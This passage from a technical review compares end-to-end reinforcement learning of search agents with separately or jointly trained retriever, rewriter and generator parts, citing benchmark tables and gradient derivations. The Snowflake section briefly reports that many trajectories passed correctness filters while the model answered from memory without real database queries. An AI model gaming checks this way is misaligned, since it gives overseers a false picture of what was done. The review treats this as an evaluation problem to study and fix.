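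Xu and colleagues had a language model generate harder questions. The model starts from a random Wikipedia document and searches for related facts until it can write a question that should take a chosen number of searches, from three to seven, to answer. A search agent then tries to answer the question four times. If every attempt fails, or one succeeds with too few searches, the first model reads its own records and the agent's, then revises the question. Only 18% of the first drafts were both correct and hard enough, but 50% were after three rounds of revision.

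They used the questions to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent with the Search-R1 method. The agent answered 32.3% of questions correctly on FRAMES, a human-written test that requires several searches, compared with 26.2% for an agent trained on the original datasets. The agents also worked with Google Search without further training, although they had learned by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so an end-to-end agent is not necessarily tied to one retriever. But if Gao and colleagues are right that the best policy depends on the retriever, an agent would probably lose some of its advantage when its retriever is replaced.

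An agent's successful attempts can also guide training in more detail than a single reward does. After each round of GRPO, Liang and colleagues find, for each question, a correct attempt that used few searches. They give the queries from that attempt as a hint to a frozen copy of the policy, then train the policy to match the copy's word-by-word predictions without the hint. They leave the passages and the answer out of the hint because the copy could otherwise skip the search, and the policy would learn to do the same.

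This method reached an average EM of 0.440 with a 3-billion-parameter model. The best competing methods that add rewards or supervision for individual steps reached 0.430. With 7 billion parameters, the lead was only 0.482 to 0.479. Many of the competing scores come from other teams' published reports, so differences this small don't settle which method is better. The similar scores do suggest that a team can get much of the benefit of step-by-step supervision without labelling any steps.

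### Letting the policy design the retrieval

In Search-R1, the policy chooses the words of a query, but the developer has already chosen the search method and the number of passages it returns. *Learning to Program Retrievals*, from October 2026, gives these choices to the policy as well. The policy writes a short Python program instead of a query, and the program can call five search functions: keyword search, embedding search, merging ranked lists, removing duplicates and reranking. For example, a program might run a different query through each kind of search, merge and rerank the results, and print the top three documents. Only the printed text enters the policy's context, so the program can process many documents without filling it.

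Average EM over the same seven test sets rose as the policy gained more control:

| What the policy could use | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.473 | 0.485 |
| Embedding and keyword search | 0.478 | 0.491 |
| All five functions | 0.487 | 0.522 |
| All five functions, with edited programs added to training | 0.515 | 0.531 |

Search-R1 scored 0.469 and 0.494 with the same two models. The smaller model with the full method therefore did better than the larger one with Search-R1. Some of this advantage may come from the reranker, a separate model with 4 billion parameters that Search-R1 didn't have.

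The last row of the table also shows a weakness of learning from the final answer. A useful program may need several good choices at once, and the policy rarely found the right combination by chance. The researchers therefore made small changes to unsuccessful programs from training, such as using a different search function or adding a reranking step. They ran the edited programs, kept those that found enough evidence, and trained the policy to write programs like them. For the smaller model, the gain from this step was twice the gain from moving from embedding search alone to all five functions. The full method therefore supervises retrieval directly, although the rest of the training rewards answers.

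Without the edited programs, the larger policy model averaged an F1 of 19.1 on questions that require counting or sorting documents across a whole collection, against 13.6 for Search-R1. It also needed 1.0 to 1.3 rounds of searching per question, compared with about 2.2, because one program could replace several searches.

### Research products

Companies have made a similar case from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a podcast from three weeks after Deep Research launched, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin explain why OpenAI trained the research agent end to end. Tobin summarised the lesson of his earlier work at a startup as "you get what you optimize for". The startup built agents as a graph of operations, in which people fixed the overall sequence of steps and language models made some of the choices. He found these agents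 quick to prototype, but they soon failed in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models also often chose poorly because they had been trained on tasks that only resembled the ones in the graph.

Fulford argued that a research agent has to change its plan when it finds something unexpected on a live web page, and she doubted that anyone could write a script that would adapt as well as a trained model. But she thought a hand-built graph made sense for a predictable workflow, and Tobin added that hard rules, such as never touching a certain database, belong in ordinary code. Fulford also credited much of the agent's analytical ability to the underlying o3 model. These are the informed views of people who built the product, but they don't come from a controlled comparison.

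Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that uses a search tool, a text-based browser and a tool for running code, and takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, and Moonshot attributes almost all of this increase to end-to-end reinforcement learning. Moonshot objects to hand-designed workflows because engineers have to rewrite them whenever the underlying model changes, and to imitating demonstrations because long tasks are hard to label and the examples go out of date when the tools change.

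Moonshot rewards a correct result but gives less credit to earlier steps in a long run. If the final reward is r and the run has T steps, step i receives

r · γ^(T − i), where γ is between 0 and 1

If γ is 0.95, for example, the first step of a correct run receives 0.81 of the reward when the run has five steps and 0.38 when it has 20. The policy therefore learns to prefer shorter routes to a correct answer. Unlike SmartRAG's fixed penalty, this rule does not penalise searches in failed runs.

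Part of Kimi-Researcher's ability comes from a mechanism that keeps important information in its context and discards documents the agent no longer needs. Moonshot says an agent without such a mechanism can fill its context within 10 rounds, while Kimi-Researcher can continue for more than 50. The improvement from 8.6% to 26.9% is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do research, but it doesn't show how the same model would have done with separately trained stages.

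Both companies went on to build broader agents. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* describes how OpenAI combined two of its agents, the research agent and Operator, and gave the result a virtual computer with two kinds of browser and a command line. AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer* reports Moonshot AI's claim that end-to-end reinforcement learning made its Kimi K2 model a "native Agent". Moonshot's help page for its current research product, *Kimi Deep Research Overview*, still lists the Kimi-Researcher report as the product's technical report.

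Research products also have to write long reports, which exact match can't score. Moonshot AI says on the launch page for its newer model, *Kimi K2*, that it uses a second model, a critic, to score work with no single correct answer. It keeps updating the critic on tasks whose answers a program can check, so that the critic stays accurate as the policy changes. This extends the method to many more tasks, but the policy then learns from another model's scores, which may be wrong.

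### The argument from scale

Tobin also said that people in the field keep trying to write something smarter than what a model would do, but that the models usually find better solutions as the field progresses. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a general version of this argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers made early progress by building in their own knowledge, but general methods based on search and learning eventually did better because they could use ever more computing power.

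A fixed sequence of one query, one retrieval and one answer reflects its designer's idea of how to do research. By Sutton's argument, a policy with general tools and enough training should eventually find a better procedure. *Kimi K2* (2025) similarly claims that agents learning from their own interactions can go beyond the limits of human-produced data. Training a model to imitate human queries is unlikely to make it search better than the people who wrote them, but rewarding it for correct answers can lead it to queries that no person would have tried.

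Some evidence suggests that larger models benefit more from this freedom. Jin and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model improved by 41% over the untrained system, but a 3-billion-parameter model improved by only 20%. On the questions about whole collections, moving from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the average F1 of the program-writing policy from 16.9 to 19.1, while Search-R1 fell from 14.0 to 13.6. Each comparison covers only two sizes of small model, so neither can show whether the pattern continues in models like those used in commercial products.

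Sutton's argument is a good reason to avoid fixed scripts, but a weaker reason to prefer one training signal over several. He was criticising systems built on human knowledge, whereas separately trained modules learn from data and can improve with more examples and computation. End-to-end agents also still depend on people's design choices, including which tools to offer, how to manage the context and how heavily to penalise each search.

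More computation helps only when the policy sometimes succeeds and the reward measures what the designers want. An exact-match reward gives full credit for a correct answer even if the search was careless, and it gives no credit for refusing a harmful request.

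## The case for separate parts trained on a shared result

A developer can use a reward for the final answer to train separate parts instead of a single policy, even if the generator is rented and its weights stay fixed. With this reward, nobody has to label the right query or passage.

Training separate parts on a shared result works only if an error in the answer leads to a useful change in an earlier part. The mathematics is simplest for the retriever.

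### How a generator can teach a retriever

The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues turns the retriever's scores into probabilities. For a question q, the probability of passage d is

P(d | q) = exp(score(q, d)) / Σ exp(score(q, d′))

where the sum runs over all the returned passages d′. The generator reads each passage separately and assigns a probability to the correct answer a. The *RAG likelihood* combines the two:

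P(a | q) = Σ P(d | q) · P(a | q, d)

This sum is also over the returned passages. Training increases the logarithm of P(a | q), which requires the correct answer but no label showing which passage is correct.

To see what the retriever learns, consider a small increase in the score of one passage d. Its own probability goes up and the probabilities of the other passages go down. Adding up these effects, the rate at which P(a | q) changes is

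P(d | q) · [P(a | q, d) − P(a | q)]

Training uses the logarithm, so this has to be divided by P(a | q). The result is

P(d | q) · P(a | q, d) / P(a | q) − P(d | q)

By Bayes' rule, the first term is the passage's *posterior* probability, its probability once the correct answer is known. The second term is its *prior* probability, before the answer is known. Training therefore changes each passage's score in proportion to the posterior minus the prior. The score rises exactly when the generator gives the correct answer a higher probability with that passage than it does on average. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) derive an equivalent formula in *REALM* for a system they built at Google.

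Suppose the retriever returns two passages for the question about the medical journal's publisher. It gives a history of the journal a probability of 0.6 and a page about the Massachusetts Medical Society 0.4. The generator gives the correct answer, "1781", a probability of 0.1 with the first passage and 0.5 with the second. Then

P(a | q) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

The posterior probabilities are 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23, for the first passage and 0.20 / 0.26, or about 0.77, for the second. A full step would lower the first passage's score by about 0.37 and raise the second's by the same amount. The retriever would then give the second passage a probability of 58% and the first 42%, and the probability of the correct answer would rise from 0.26 to 0.33. Actual steps are much smaller.

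Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that computes the sum again for every token, so that one answer can draw on several passages. In one example, the model wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway that named *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. A passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had a high posterior when the model wrote "Sun". The posteriors then evened out across the passages for the rest of the title, which the generator could complete from its own weights.

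The method is weak at the start of training, because if the retriever returns irrelevant passages, the generator learns to ignore them. The answer then has the same probability whichever passage the generator reads, so each passage's posterior probability equals its prior and the retriever stops learning. To avoid this, Guu and colleagues first trained their retriever on an easier task, finding the document that a given sentence came from. Lewis and colleagues started with a retriever that had already learned from labelled passages, so in both cases training on the shared result improved a retriever that already worked fairly well.

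Guu and colleagues also showed that a team can train the document encoder without stopping to rebuild the index after every change. A second program rebuilt the index in the background every several hundred training steps. The system used the slightly outdated index only to choose candidate passages, then recomputed their scores with the current weights. Lewis and colleagues still scored higher on Natural Questions with a fixed document encoder (44.5 against 40.4), although the two systems also had different generators.

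### Rewriter, selector and generator

This gradient can't train a part that writes its query in words. *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023), by Ma, Gong and colleagues, describes an early solution, which used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to rewrite questions as queries. The reward came from the answers of a separate reader, a language model whose weights stayed fixed.

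*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to three trained parts in a system called MMOA-RAG. A rewriter splits the question into simpler ones, and a fixed retriever finds ten passages in total. A selector lists the numbers of the useful passages, and a generator answers from those alone. All three trained parts receive the F1 score of the final answer as their reward, minus any penalties of their own. The rewriter loses 0.5 for writing more than four questions, the selector loses 1 for repeated or badly formatted passage numbers, and the generator loses 0.5 for an overlong answer.

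The three parts share the weights of one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and only their prompts and inputs differ. This saves computation, but an engineer can't replace the selector's weights without replacing the generator's too. The system resembles SmartRAG in this respect. The main difference is that each part here receives only what its job requires, so the generator never receives the passages that the selector rejected.

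Joint training starts after a supervised warm-up. The rewriter learns from data published by Ma and colleagues, and the generator learns from reference answers. The selector learns from crude labels that mark a passage as useful if it shares even one significant word with the question or the answer. Chen and colleagues also tried labels from GPT-4o, but the results were disappointing.

An example from the paper shows what joint training added. The question was what the conference in which the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team now competes was called from 1988 to 1996. After the warm-up alone, the rewriter produced only a query about which conference the team competes in. None of the ten retrieved passages contained the answer, the selector kept eight of them, and the generator wrongly answered "Yankee Conference". After joint training, the rewriter added a second query, "name of the conference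 from 1988 to 1996". The first result for this query was a passage about the America East Conference that gives its former name. The selector kept only that passage, and the generator correctly answered "North Atlantic Conference". The second query doesn't mention Vermont, and a human annotator might have rejected it as too vague, but it worked with this retriever.

The F1 scores also improved on all three test sets. Questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA require facts from several documents, while those in AmbigQA can usually be answered from one.

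| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 46.5 | 44.5 | 45.9 |
| Three parts after the warm-up | 44.7 | 43.0 | 46.7 |
| Three parts after joint training | 48.3 | 46.4 | 48.6 |

The gain over the warm-up comes partly from the crudeness of those selector labels, and the warm-up used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, so the gain doesn't show how much training the parts together helped. The ablations are more informative. Chen and colleagues repeated the joint training, leaving one part out of the training each time, and the full version did best on every test set. Leaving out the selector did the least harm, apparently because the generator had learned to ignore irrelevant passages. When they removed the selector from the system altogether, F1 on HotpotQA fell only from 48.3 to 47.9, while removing the rewriter lowered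 it to 47.1. Independent researchers have also compared joint and separate tuning directly.

### A trained searcher with a fixed generator

A developer who can't change the generator can still train the parts that come before it. In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a 7-billion-parameter model only to search. The searcher starts with the results for the user's original question. In each round, it writes a query, receives up to eight passages, keeps at most three and decides whether to continue. The main set-up has a maximum of three rounds. A generator with fixed weights then answers from the passages the searcher kept.

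The reward is the improvement over simple retrieval:

reward = accuracy with the searcher's passages − accuracy with the top passages for the original question

An answer counts as accurate if it contains the reference answer or another language model judges that it does. The subtraction is meant to stop the searcher from getting credit for questions that simple retrieval already handles. But Jiang and colleagues removed those questions from the training data, so the second term was always zero and the reward was just the accuracy of the answer.

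This filter reduced the dataset from 169,615 questions to 70,286. The searcher needed only about 2,400 of them, while Search-R1 trained on about 170,000. Each training step took longer for s3 because the generator had to produce answers and a model had to judge them, but there were only 20 steps. Training took 114 minutes, compared with 3,780 for Search-R1 on the same hardware. The searcher had less to learn because it didn't have to produce answers in the right form.

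Which system gives better answers depends on the measure. With a fixed 7-billion-parameter generator, s3 averaged 56.1% accuracy over six test sets, and Search-R1 with a model of the same size averaged 52.7%. On exact match, s3 scored 17.7% and Search-R1 scored 43.6%. Exact match gives no credit for "The 44th President of the United States was Barack Obama" when the reference is "Barack Obama". Search-R1 had learned to give short answers because its reward required them, while the generator in s3 had no such training. Each system therefore did better on the measure closest to its own reward. Jiang and colleagues report that their accuracy measure agreed with human judgement in 96.4% of sampled cases and exact match in 15.8%, so accuracy is probably the better guide to whether the answers were right.

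Another comparison separated search quality from answer style by giving the passages that Search-R1 had found to the same fixed generators. s3's lead then fell to between 1.1 and 2.1 points. On MuSiQue, a difficult test that requires several facts, Search-R1's passages led to better answers with all three generators. s3's smaller training run therefore produced a searcher of similar quality overall, but a weaker one for some questions that require long chains of facts.

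### Training the retriever alongside the agent

Neither s3 nor Search-R1 trains the retriever. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in such systems, training penalises the policy when the retriever misses the evidence, even if the query was sensible. The retriever gets no corrective signal, so it will make the same mistake again. They call this the "information-credit gap".

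BRIDGE, published in September 2026, trains the policy with GRPO and also trains a small set of added weights in the query encoder. The document encoder and the index stay fixed. The policy receives three passages per search, but the retriever learns from a longer list of candidates, 40 in the medical experiments.

The retriever learns from two signals. The first is the RAG likelihood, calculated at every search. The second divides the advantage of the whole attempt among the passages in proportion to their posteriors. In the example with posteriors of 0.23 and 0.77, an attempt with an advantage of 1.73 would give the journal's history a credit of 0.40 and the page about the Society 1.33. But if the generator misread the page about the Society and the attempt had an advantage of −0.58, the credits would be −0.13 and −0.45, so the more helpful passage would get most of the penalty.

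The RAG likelihood counters this error because it depends on how much a passage supports the correct answer, even if the policy answers wrongly. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a question about the father of the performer of *Je dis aime*. The policy identified the performer as Matthieu Chedid and searched for his father. A passage gave the father's name, Louis Chedid, but the policy still answered wrongly and earned no reward. The likelihood could still train the retriever to treat this passage as useful. It also provides a training signal when every attempt at a question fails and GRPO has no differences in reward to compare.

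The order of training matters too. Xiao and colleagues started from VT-Search, an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed retriever. Adjusting the retriever and then training the policy improved most results. The reverse order helped less overall and sometimes made the agent worse. A policy can't learn to use evidence that the retriever never finds, so it makes sense to improve the retriever first.

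BRIDGE makes this order part of the training objective. Let θ be the policy's weights and η the retriever's. The aim is to

maximise reward(θ, η), where η maximises the RAG likelihood for the current θ

The policy should get the highest possible reward when paired with the retriever that suits it best. Finding the best retriever for every version of the policy would take too long, so BRIDGE alternates between updating the two. The policy makes several attempts at each question with the current retriever. At regular intervals, BRIDGE updates the retriever on these attempts, then updates the policy on the same attempts.

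The team tested the ingredients with a 3-billion-parameter model and measured average exact match over seven test sets:

| How the retriever learned | Exact match | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained (VT-Search) | 34.7 | |
| From the reward, alongside the policy | 35.0 | 0.3 |
| From the RAG likelihood, alongside the policy | 35.5 | 0.8 |
| From the RAG likelihood, before the policy | 35.9 | 1.2 |
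| From both signals (BRIDGE) | 40.3 | 5.6 |

The retriever learned very little from the reward alone. This fits another of the team's measurements, in which the reward varied much less with the retriever's weights than with the policy's. The last row is more surprising, because the gain from both signals together is about five times the sum of their separate gains. The two signals could complement each other, as in the example of the misread page, but an interaction this large needs independent replication.

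Training the retriever roughly doubled the training time, from 38.4 to 79.4 hours. To compare the systems at similar training times, Xiao and colleagues also gave VT-Search twice as many attempts per question, which took 82.4 hours. This raised VT-Search's average on the four test sets that require several facts from 21.7 to 23.3, while BRIDGE scored 31.3, so BRIDGE's gain probably did not come only from extra computation. BRIDGE's advantage was smaller for larger models. With 7 billion parameters, it averaged 48.2 over all seven test sets, compared with 45.9 for VT-Search.

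### Larger programs and Baidu's search system

DSPy, a programming framework from Stanford, was designed for systems that make many language-model calls. Developers of these systems may want to tune the prompts as well as the weights. The developer specifies the inputs and outputs of each module and supplies a way to score the final result. An optimiser then tries different instructions and worked examples for each module and keeps the ones that raise the score. Because this method changes only text, it also works with a model that the developer rents.

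*Multi-module GRPO* (2025) extends the approach to model weights. It runs the program several times, groups the calls by module and uses the final scores to train the model that handles them. Combining this with prompt tuning worked better than prompt tuning alone. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization* (2026) trains one module, the planner, by reinforcement learning while the rest of the system runs.

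*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), from the Chinese search company Baidu, describes a system with four agents: a Master that judges how complex a request is, a Planner that breaks it into smaller tasks, an Executor that runs the tools and a Writer that composes the answer. Baidu adopts joint optimisation in the style of MMOA-RAG, which several Baidu researchers helped develop. The company's interest suggests that the method is practical enough for a large search business, but doesn't show how much the method improves answers for users.

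### Swapping parts and sharing credit

One objection to joint training is that the parts may adapt to each other. A rewriter might learn to write queries that work well with only one retriever, and a generator might rely on one selector's choices. Replacing one part could then undo much of the benefit of training them together, even though the parts are still separate.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They trained MMOA-RAG with one retriever and tested it with two others. Its F1 lead over the best competing method fell from between 1.8 and 2.7 points to between 0.3 and 1.4. Its scores still rose, from 48.3 to about 57 on HotpotQA, because the new retrievers were better, but most of the advantage of joint training disappeared. Co-adaptation could explain the smaller lead, or the better retrievers may have left fewer mistakes for the rewriter and selector to correct.

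The results for s3 are more encouraging. Jiang and colleagues trained the searcher with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen generator, and it improved that generator's accuracy over simple retrieval by 7.0 points. The improvement was 7.6 points with a smaller Qwen model and 7.8 with Claude 3 Haiku, a commercial model from another company. The searcher had evidently learned to find passages that are useful to generators in general. Keeping the generator fixed during training probably helped, since the generator couldn't adapt to the searcher.

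Another objection is that credit assignment remains a problem. Suppose the rewriter in MMOA-RAG writes an excellent query, but the selector discards the passage with the answer. Both parts then receive the same F1 score of zero. Chen and colleagues partly solve this problem with a second network that predicts the reward from the information available to each part. Once the selector has discarded the right passage, the predicted reward for the generator is already low, so training doesn't penalize the generator much for failing. But the prediction for the rewriter can't account for a mistake that the selector hasn't made yet. Over many questions, good queries should still earn higher rewards than bad ones on average, so the main drawback is the extra training required. Other researchers try to reduce the amount of extra training by fitting a local reward for each part to the shared one.

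Training only one part avoids much of the confusion about which part caused a result. In s3, different attempts at a question use the same retriever and generator, so differences in reward come mostly from the searcher's choices. However, the searcher can't make up for a weak generator, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge may not benefit fully from better passages. A developer who can train both parts may therefore get better answers by doing so, although it becomes harder to tell which part caused the improvement.

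## Whether joint training gives better answers

Many of the reported gains from joint training come from comparisons with weaker systems. SmartRAG was compared mainly with a system that used queries from GPT-4, which had not been trained for the task, and MMOA-RAG's three parts were first trained on crude labels before joint training. A better test keeps the parts and the questions the same and changes only the training.

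### The same parts, tuned separately and together

Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at the American bank Capital One, in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Each system retrieves five passages from Wikipedia once, then answers. They paired two retrievers, MiniLM (23 million parameters) and MPNet (109 million), with two generators, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and tuned all four pairs on HotpotQA and PopQA.

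For independent tuning, the query encoder learned from questions labelled with relevant passages, and the generator learned to answer from passages found by the untuned retriever. The team then combined them without further training. For joint tuning, both parts learned together from the RAG likelihood. The document vectors stayed fixed in both cases. The table gives averages over the four pairs, with recall measured for the top five passages. The joint row is for the version that computes the likelihood token by token.

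| Tuning | HotpotQA EM | HotpotQA recall | Hours | PopQA EM | PopQA recall | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 19.1 | 0 | 12.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Retriever only | 11.1 | 21.4 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 30.8 | 0.4 |
| Generator only | 28.4 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 17.4 | 2.9 |
| Both, independently | 29.3 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| Both, jointly | 29.5 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 8.0 |

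Joint tuning led on average by 0.2 points of exact match on HotpotQA and by 1.0 on PopQA. On HotpotQA, it scored about a point higher with both MPNet pairs but 0.5 and 1.1 points lower with the MiniLM pairs. On PopQA, it scored higher with three of the four pairs, by up to 2.4 points. The paper gives no error bars, so the HotpotQA result is best read as a tie and the PopQA result as a small lead at most.

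Joint tuning improved retrieval more consistently than it improved answers. Recall was higher with every pair on both datasets, but the higher recall did little to improve the answers. Exact match is higher than recall in the last two rows, so the generator must answer many questions from its weights or from passages that the recall score doesn't count.

The extra training time was substantial, and the hours in the table don't include the search for good learning rates (the size of each training step). Lawton and colleagues considered nine rates for each part, which takes 18 runs if the parts are tuned separately. Trying every combination in joint tuning would take 81 runs, or almost 4,000 hours on HotpotQA, so they reused the rates from a two-phase method that tunes the generator first and the retriever afterwards. Joint tuning might have done better with rates chosen for it. Independent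 tuning might also have done better, because the team trained its retriever in batches of only eight questions and thinks larger batches could help.

They advise tuning the parts independently if passage labels exist, and otherwise using joint or two-phase tuning. The two-phase method scored 30.0 on HotpotQA and 41.0 on PopQA, so it is a serious alternative. It is unclear whether it takes longer than joint tuning, because the paper's main table lists 61.0 hours for it on HotpotQA, but the times for the individual pairs are between 35 and 39 hours.

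### Better retrieval with worse answers

A joint method can also improve the retriever while the answers get slightly worse. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports this for an earlier method called VRAG. During training, VRAG adds a *posterior retriever*, which receives the correct answer along with the question and so can find useful passages more easily. The ordinary retriever learns alongside it and is used alone after training.

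On TriviaQA, VRAG ranked the best passage, as chosen by GPT-4o, first for 36.8% of questions, compared with 36.0% for training on the RAG likelihood. Yet its exact match was lower, at 72.3 compared with 72.8. Cao and colleagues report the same divergence on MS MARCO, but there only one of the two answer scores fell, by 0.1 points, and the other rose. These declines are small, but they show that better retrieval scores don't guarantee better answers.

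Cao and colleagues blame unreliable gradients. Their own method, JSA-RAG, uses the posterior retriever only to propose passages and then checks each proposal against the ordinary retriever and the generator. Let Q(d | q, a) be the probability that the posterior retriever gives to passage d. The weight of the passage is

w(d) = P(d | q) · P(a | q, d) / Q(d | q, a)

A newly proposed passage replaces the current one with probability

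min(1, w(new) / w(current))

In the earlier example, the numerator of this fraction is 0.06 for the journal's history and 0.20 for the page about the Massachusetts Medical Society. If the posterior retriever proposes each half the time, their weights are 0.12 and 0.40. A proposed move from the history to the Society's page always succeeds, and a proposed move back succeeds 30% of the time. Over many proposals, the Society's page is the current passage about 77% of the time, which matches its posterior probability. The two retrievers and the generator then learn from the sampled passages as if a person had labelled them.

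On TriviaQA, JSA-RAG raised the rate of ranking the best passage first to 37.4% and the exact-match score to 75.2. Each training step took about a third longer than with the RAG likelihood.

In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues froze the retriever after joint training and trained the generator alone, giving it the top ten passages together. VRAG's exact match on TriviaQA rose from 72.3 to 75.5, and JSA-RAG's lead over it shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6. Reading ten passages at once may account for some of this, but the gain also suggests that a round of separate training can recover much of what a poor joint method loses. All three methods they compared are joint, so their results can't show that joint training beats separate training.

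Another of their findings suggests that studies with a fixed index underestimate how far a retriever can improve. When they also trained the document encoder on a collection of 68,000 passages, rebuilding the index every 100 steps, the share of questions with the right passage ranked first rose from 40.4% to 49.4%. Each rebuild took under two minutes. On Wikipedia, a rebuild took six hours, and rebuilding every few thousand steps brought only marginal gains. However, a developer with passage labels can also train the document encoder separately.

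### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

CoSearch comes close to a direct test of joint training for agents that search repeatedly. Zeng and colleagues compared their jointly trained ranker to one trained on a separate relevance dataset and frozen while the agent learned. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, average F1 over seven test sets was 0.568 with the joint ranker, 0.553 with the frozen ranker, and 0.546 with no ranker.

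The joint ranker was rewarded both for the final answer and for placing a passage with the correct answer near the top. Without the ranking reward, the joint version scored 0.552, no better than the frozen ranker, so the final-answer reward alone was not enough to produce the lead. The comparison also gave the joint ranker an advantage, because it was trained on the agent's own queries while the frozen ranker was trained on other data.

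*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) reports the opposite result for a system that writes long research reports. A planner writes a research plan, and an answerer carries it out and writes the report. Each has its own small set of added weights on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In staged training, the planner learns first, from rewards for the plan, and the answerer then learns with the planner fixed. In joint training, both learn at once from a single reward for the final report.

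| Training | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start only | 36.3 | 39.1 | 63.8 |
| Joint | 37.1 | 38.3 | 66.9 |
| Staged | 41.8 | 42.0 | 71.4 |

On HealthBench, a test of health advice, joint training left the system slightly worse than its starting point. When Hussain and colleagues had GPT-4.1 carry out the plans, the staged planner still led the joint one by 2.3 to 3.9 points, so its plans were better. But the staged planner was also rewarded directly for covering a list of points that a good report should include, whereas the joint planner benefited from such a list only through the score of the finished report. The experiment changes both the schedule and the rewards, so it can't show which mattered.

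Roblox, the online game platform, found a similar advantage for specific rewards in a single model that interprets players' searches. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding rewards for the separate parts of the model's output scored 3.5 points higher than using a single end-to-end reward. The score measures how high the relevant games rank in the search results, and the system does not write answers.

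Sharing weights may also put joint training at a disadvantage. *Planner Matters!* (2026) compares training only a planner with training a planner and an actor that share their weights. On Amazon tasks, the system succeeded 68.3% of the time when only the planner was trained and 48.8% when both were trained jointly. On three other sets of tasks, joint training did worse on one, the same on another and better on the third. The paper attributes the worse results to conflicting goals within one set of weights and suggests that separate weights might help, though training them would take about twice the resources. In CoSearch, giving the agent and the ranker shared weights lowered F1 from 0.568 to 0.559.

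Joint training sometimes adds little because training one part alone produces most of the gain. *Re³Rank* (2026) describes a ranking system in which a generator reasons about the candidate passages and a scorer orders them. Training the scorer alone raised recall in the top three by 4.62 points, and training the generator together with the scorer added another 0.35 points.

### Skills that did not combine

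The strongest evidence against separate training comes from Snowflake, a cloud database company. Snowflake wanted a small model to answer questions such as which suppliers a port strike affects and how much the customer spent with those suppliers last quarter. The model has to find the affected suppliers on the web and then use their names in a database query. Snowflake's *HybridDeepResearch* is a benchmark for this kind of question.

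Snowflake trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful trajectories from database tasks, web searches, or a mix of both. It then tested each version on 120 hard questions and counted a question as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct.

| Training data | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 30.8% |
| Database tasks | 31.7% |
| Web searches | 15.8% |
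| Both kinds, mixed | 29.2% |
| Tasks that need both sources | 59.2% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 60.8% |

One question is worth 0.8 points, so only the drop after web-search training stands out among the first four rows. Neither skill transferred to the combined task, even when one model learned both. Snowflake's explanation is that these trajectories never use one tool's output as the other's input.

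The last two rows show that the benefit came mostly from supervised examples of the whole task. Reinforcement learning added two solved questions, although it also raised the average accuracy of single attempts from 23.8% to 27.2%. The original training lacked practice in passing results between the tools, which a developer can supply without an end-to-end reward. These results are Snowflake's measurements of its own product.

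Combined tasks need careful checking too. For an early set of such tasks, Snowflake examined a stronger model's trajectories that had passed the usual correctness filters. In 79.5% of them, the model had answered from memory without running a meaningful database query. Training with an outcome reward would have rewarded these trajectories too. For the final training set, Snowflake therefore hid a linking fact in one source. For example, a store's name might appear only in the result of a database query, and the web documents about that store would be invented, so the model couldn't already know the answer. Snowflake kept a task only if answering it required both sources.

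### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Computation is the most obvious thing to equalise. BRIDGE's researchers approximated this by giving the system without a trained retriever twice as many attempts. Search-E1 took 17.4 hours to train, against 3.5 for an ordinary run of 200 steps, so Liang and colleagues added a control that ran GRPO alone for 700 steps, the same number as the full method. At the speed of the ordinary run, 700 steps would take only about 12 hours, so matching the steps did not quite match the computation. Another option is to match the number of attempts. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a system that learned from about 410,000 attempts, and its researchers gave two rivals roughly as many by training one for 1,600 steps and the other for 200. These controls are careful, but none compares separate with joint training of the same parts.

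Equal data is harder to define, because independent tuning can use passage labels that joint tuning doesn't need. Comparing the methods on the same questions ignores the cost of those labels. For a developer who has no labels yet, it is more useful to compare them on the same annotation budget, which would let the joint method train on more questions.

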